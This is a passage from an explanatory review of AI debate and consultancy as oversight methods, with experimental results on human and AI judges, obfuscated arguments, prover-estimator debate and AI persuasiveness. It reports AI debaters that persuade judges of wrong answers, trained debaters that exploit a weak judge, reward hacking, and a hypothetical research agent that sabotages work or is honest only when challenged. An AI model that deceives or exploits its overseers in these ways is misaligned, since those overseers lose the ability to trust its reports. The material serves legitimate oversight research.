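The residents' statements helped the judge because neither lawyer could forge them. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Both debaters may have seen it, but if one says heads and the other says tails, the judge has only their word to go on and has to know which debater is honest.

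However, a judge can sometimes rely on a claim without checking it if an opponent could have exposed it as false. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each can reveal a single pixel to the judge. Alice can also describe the colour of any pixel. If she lies about one, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't challenge her description, the judge has some reason to accept it without having to trust her. When the researchers played the game informally, they found it extremely difficult to lie successfully.

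Consultancy lacks this protection because the consultant has no opponent. The judge can ask the consultant for evidence, but has to know what to ask for. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong decision, the judge had failed to get important evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that when a user decides whether to accept a single model's answer, the interaction has the structure of consultancy. The user can check the model's arithmetic regardless of what the model believes, but if it cites a weather report he can't see, he has to trust that it read and described the report correctly.

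### Assigned sides

Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their answers to avoid forcing anyone to lie. Most experimenters assign the sides instead. Michael and colleagues assigned them so that one debater would defend the correct answer and the other a wrong one, which let them test whether the judge could tell which was correct.

"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" reports an experiment with 19 people, including 12 students from New York University's debate team. Debaters argued over the answer to a question about a science fiction story that the judges couldn't read, and could reveal short quotations that the judges knew were genuine. Judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time after consultancies, in which a single consultant argued for one answer without an opponent. When a human consultant had to defend the wrong answer, judges believed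 it 40% of the time. The participants were therefore fairly good at defending answers they had reason to think were false, and an opponent made such answers easier to reject.

GPT-4 did not show the same pattern. Judges were right 78% of the time after its debates and 80% after its consultancies, and they were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could catch GPT-4 in badly executed lies but had no equally clear sign when it was honest. This was a limitation of a 2023 model, so the result is no reason to expect that judges would catch newer models lying.

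In 2024, Khan and colleagues used stronger AI debaters on the same kind of reading task. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after reading debates, compared with 60% without help. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The debaters got better at defending both answers, but improved more at defending the correct one.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine kinds of question, with AI judges. Debate beat assigned consultancy throughout. It was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had an article the judge couldn't read, and even then it didn't help the weakest judge. On questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all.

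Assigned consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate. The consultant in these experiments defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right only 50% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a critique of using assigned consultancy as a benchmark for this kind of research and studies open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend.

### Chosen sides

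When a consultant chooses its own side, the judge's accuracy depends much more on what the consultant thinks. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the consultant argued for the answer it gave when asked the question directly. That answer was right on 88% of questions with an article, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. But the judge found right and wrong choices about equally convincing.

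Suppose a consultant is right 84% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. The judge will choose correctly on 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 77% of all questions, but on only 10% of the questions the consultant gets wrong. Finding the argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of whether the answer is right. The judge's accuracy comes entirely from the consultant's knowledge and its willingness to argue for what it thinks.

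Kenton and colleagues also found that judges were fooled more often by consultants that had chosen a wrong answer (open consultancy) than by consultants that had been assigned one. Their explanation is that consultants choose wrongly on harder-than-average questions, which the judge is likely to find hard too. This is simpler than another possible explanation, that sincerity made the arguments more convincing. When consultants defended correct answers, choice seemed to make little difference. This isn't strong evidence that belief is irrelevant, because the researchers selected the open consultancies from the assigned ones, so the two groups contained mostly the same sessions.

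In their open debates, one debater defended the answer it would have given directly and the other had to oppose it. Judges followed the first debater's choice less often than they followed an open consultant's, so they were slightly less accurate when the choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. An opponent therefore makes the judge less dependent on what the first debater believes, but also somewhat more likely to reject its correct answers. Open debate still differs from the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, because the second debater couldn't agree with the first.

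### Judges with opinions of their own

Michael and colleagues' judges had no opinions about the stories before the debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested claims on which people already had views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from GPT-4o. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks.

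In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a similar experiment on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and consultant. In both experiments, the researchers assigned the sides. The table shows how often people chose the correct answer before and after each protocol.

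| Human judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In both experiments, people became more accurate after debates but not, overall, after consultancies. Sceptics improved with both protocols, with no statistically significant difference between the two. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports a 4–10% advantage for debate over consultancy.

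The 16-point increase in the newer experiment is less impressive than it looks because people who saw debates started well below the 50% expected from guessing, and would probably have improved just by guessing again. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, and for a group of that size, a final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. The result still suggests that debate can correct false beliefs, because an improvement this large would be unlikely if people were equally likely to change their minds in either direction (p = .028).

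Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but a small Gemma model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could have been due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The stronger AI judges probably knew many of the answers already, while the smallest may have been poor at evaluating the arguments.

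Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates, after instructing some judges to hold true general beliefs about the topic and others false ones. On panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer more often than they adopted one (25.8% versus 17.7% in panels of three). Carro and colleagues note that this could challenge the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judges had no reward for winning and tended to join the majority, so the result is better evidence about how to organise a jury than about whether debaters can refute falsehoods.

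None of these experiments on judges with prior opinions trained the debaters to win, so they don't directly test the incentives in the original proposal. Carro and colleagues cite a few recent experiments that did. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters against copies of themselves improved judges' accuracy. In 2026, Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues reported the same year that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers intended. Training can evidently produce the incentives Irving and colleagues wanted, but debaters have less incentive to be right if they can win by exploiting the judge.

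### Errors that nobody can locate

A debater can believe, correctly, that an argument is wrong and still be unable to refute it. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that this happened when people debated physics puzzles. The person defending the wrong answer could give a long argument, and neither debater could confidently say which part was mistaken, though both knew the conclusion was false. Researchers call such an argument an obfuscated argument.

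Suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor her opponent Bob can tell which. If Bob has to challenge a single step, he has a 1% chance of picking the false one. His sincere disbelief in the conclusion doesn't help him, because the judge can't tell it from pretended disbelief.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had already addressed a related weakness in the original theory, which assumed that an honest debater could carry out an exponentially long computation. The paper's protocols need only a feasible amount of computation, but the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could check. For a large computer program, this would mean explaining how and why every part works.

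Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a way to keep debates short. It gives the debaters different tasks:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
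4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something the judge can decide.

Bob can now win without finding the false step. In the example, he can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 0.99. If errors in different steps are independent, the probability that every step is true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. Alice can win only by showing that one of his probabilities is wrong, but a step she picks at random will be true 99% of the time, which matches the probability he gave. Bob therefore wins when neither of them can find a flaw.

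This creates a problem for honest provers. Suppose all 100 steps are true and each deserves a probability of 0.999. The whole argument then has a probability of about 0.90, but Bob can reduce it to 0.37 by saying 0.99 for each step, and Alice may be unable to show that any single estimate is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Their protocol rejects a true claim if the prover can't find a stable argument for it. They consider this safer than accepting unstable arguments, because the protocol can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

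Given their assumptions, they prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computation. They corrected the main theorem in a July 2026 revision because the earlier definition of stability contained an error. "Honest" again has a technical meaning. Bob's probabilities have to be ones that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, but they need not be his own degrees of belief. The proof obtains them by repeatedly playing Alice's strategy against itself.

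It is unclear how often obfuscated arguments will arise in practice. Michael and colleagues did not find them to be a significant problem, but their debaters could quote the passages that settled a question. An AI system defending a large piece of software or a scientific theory would have many more places to hide an error.

### Honesty after training

Developers don't plan to hold a debate about everything a model does. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl and colleagues consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs makes four claims: the agent has become good at the debate game, this skill implies that it is mostly honest, it won't become much less honest during use, and the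 company can tolerate some errors.

This argument treats honesty as a product of training, so it doesn't assume that the debaters start out honest. It does require continued training to keep them honest and some guarantee that they will explore enough strategies, since training can't reward an honest strategy they never try.

Honesty matters more in the safety case than in a single debate. A judge who hears a good rebuttal can reject a false answer whatever the debaters believe, but a company that acts on the agent's results without hearing a rebuttal needs the agent to give true answers even when nobody challenges it. Success in debates is only indirect evidence that it will, because the agent might give true answers only when it expects an opponent. The agent could also be sincere but mistaken, and establishing its sincerity would not reveal the mistake.

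### Persuading people from an assigned side

A persuader without an opponent can change people's minds even when it argues for the wrong answer. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, GPT-4o defended whichever answer the researchers had assigned. It changed people's minds 74.7% of the time when it correctly opposed their initial judgement, and 50.7% of the time when their initial judgement was correct and it argued against it. The likelihood ratio is 0.747/0.507, or about 1.5, so people who were persuaded had only weak evidence that the consultant was right.

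GPT-4o was more persuasive when it defended the truth, but it still talked people out of a right answer slightly more often than into one, in about 71 sessions compared with about 62. This happened because most people's initial judgements were correct, which gave it more chances to mislead them.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues paired 900 people with either another person or GPT-4 for short online debates on social and political questions, and assigned the sides at random. When GPT-4 had some basic personal information about its opponents, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without this information, there was no clear difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 and human debaters.

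GPT-4 was randomly assigned a side to defend, so its success can't have required it to agree with that side. If it had a consistent neutral answer to each question, it would have argued against that answer in about half the debates. But the 64.4% average doesn't show that agreement made no difference, because the average would be the same if the model were more persuasive 70% of the time when its side matched its neutral answer and 58.8% of the time when it didn't.

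In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Champion debaters have long practice in defending sides they didn't choose, so they can't be treated as sincere advocates in this comparison. The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion, because people gave up money instead of just changing a rating on a scale. A donor moved by such an appeal has learned that the system can make a good case for the charity, but would need other evidence to know whether it would have recommended the charity without being asked to raise money.
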